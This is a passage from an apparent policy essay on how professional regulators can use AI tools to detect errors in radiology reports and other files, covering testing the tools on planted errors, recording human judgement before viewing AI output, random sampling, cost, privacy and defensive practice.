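An overseer that refuses to use AI will read far fewer files. An overseer that uses AI can remain a reasonably independent check if it tests the tool on known errors and has its staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

The tests are necessary because results vary a lot. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. It also describes a commercial program for catching left-right confusions that was only 36% accurate, while an AI prototype reached 97.4%. But *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reports that two later models did badly when given no examples. Zhou and colleagues gave their models examples and refined the instructions on 100 reports, which may be why they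 did better. Newer models may well do better than all of these, but an overseer can't assume that its own set-up will.

The test should also match the errors the overseer is worried about. Zhou and colleagues left out misdiagnoses and any report that could be checked only by looking at the scan again. Their 83% is therefore the AI's detection rate for mistakes that were visible in the text. A tool that reads only reports would miss a tumour that the radiologist never mentioned. The overseer should include errors made by professionals who used AI, keep the test cases secret from the supplier, and repeat the test after every update.

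The case for recording human judgement first rests on less direct evidence. Second readers in English breast screening moved towards a colleague's decision to recall when they could see it, and a reviewer may well do the same with an AI's answer. Nobody appears to have tested in an oversight body whether the order matters. But in the trial described in *AI Consilium*, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so showing its answer second probably loses little. The screening software shows that hiding an opinion can be very simple. If the system stores the reviewer's first and final answers, the overseer can also count how often its staff abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's answer.

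When AI sorts thousands of files to decide which ones people will read, staff can't review them all first. The overseer should then also read a random sample of the files the AI passed. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the AI passed 9,465, of which 60 contained a serious error. If the regulator had a similar batch every month and staff read 50 of the passed files each time, they would read about four files with such errors in a year and notice about three of the errors. That's a small number, but the regulator would learn from each one about a kind of mistake its AI misses.

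### Cost, privacy, scarce experts and defensive practice

Proofreading reports costs much less than redoing the work from the scans. In the GPT-4 study, the fastest human reader took 25 seconds and cost $0.42 per report, while the AI took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03. At that rate, a person could proofread 300 reports for about $126. If rereading each scan took 15 minutes (an invented figure), redoing the 350 reports in the worked example would take almost 90 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements.

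However, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. A sample of 300 reports gives nearly as precise an estimate for a million reports as for ten thousand. A national regulator can therefore afford a good estimate for the whole country, even if it can't afford one for every hospital. It could use AI or complaints to decide where to look more closely, and reserve blind re-performance for the random sample, which shows whether the rest of the system is working.

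Checking original evidence exposes confidential files to more strangers. Zhou and colleagues removed patients' identifiers before anyone, human or AI, searched for errors. An overseer can also run an open model on its own computers instead of sending records to a supplier. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* examined this option. Recordings of visits are harder to anonymise. A clinic could delete most of them quickly but keep any that relate to a complaint, plus a few chosen at random for an outside auditor. That would protect most patients' privacy, but the recording would often be gone by the time a patient complained.

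Qualified reviewers can be scarce, but some checks don't need the most experienced ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, junior radiologists caught about as many errors as senior ones. England's use of radiographers to read mammograms suggests that professions can also train new groups of reviewers, although each radiographer has to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. In a small specialty, where every qualified reviewer may know the person under review, the overseer could send the files abroad with the names removed.

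**Defensive practice.** Professionals who expect an audit may order unnecessary tests, write notes mainly to protect themselves, or avoid firm conclusions. An overseer should watch for these habits, because counting only wrong answers can miss them. In Houston's blind tests of firearms examiners, which covered 51 cases between 2015 and 2021, the examiners gave no wrong answers but called 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer inconclusive. The testing may not have caused the inconclusive answers, since the examiners were not supposed to know which cases were tests.

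Fear can also stop people from reporting mistakes. In July 2026 the health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament that NHS staff were afraid to speak up, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). An overseer could reduce that fear by using random audits mainly to estimate error rates and find faulty tools, and by disciplining individuals only for recklessness, concealment or repeated failures. Professionals would then have less to fear from an honest mistake, but some would also feel less pressure to check the AI's work. The overseer could measure error rates before and after the change to see which effect was larger.
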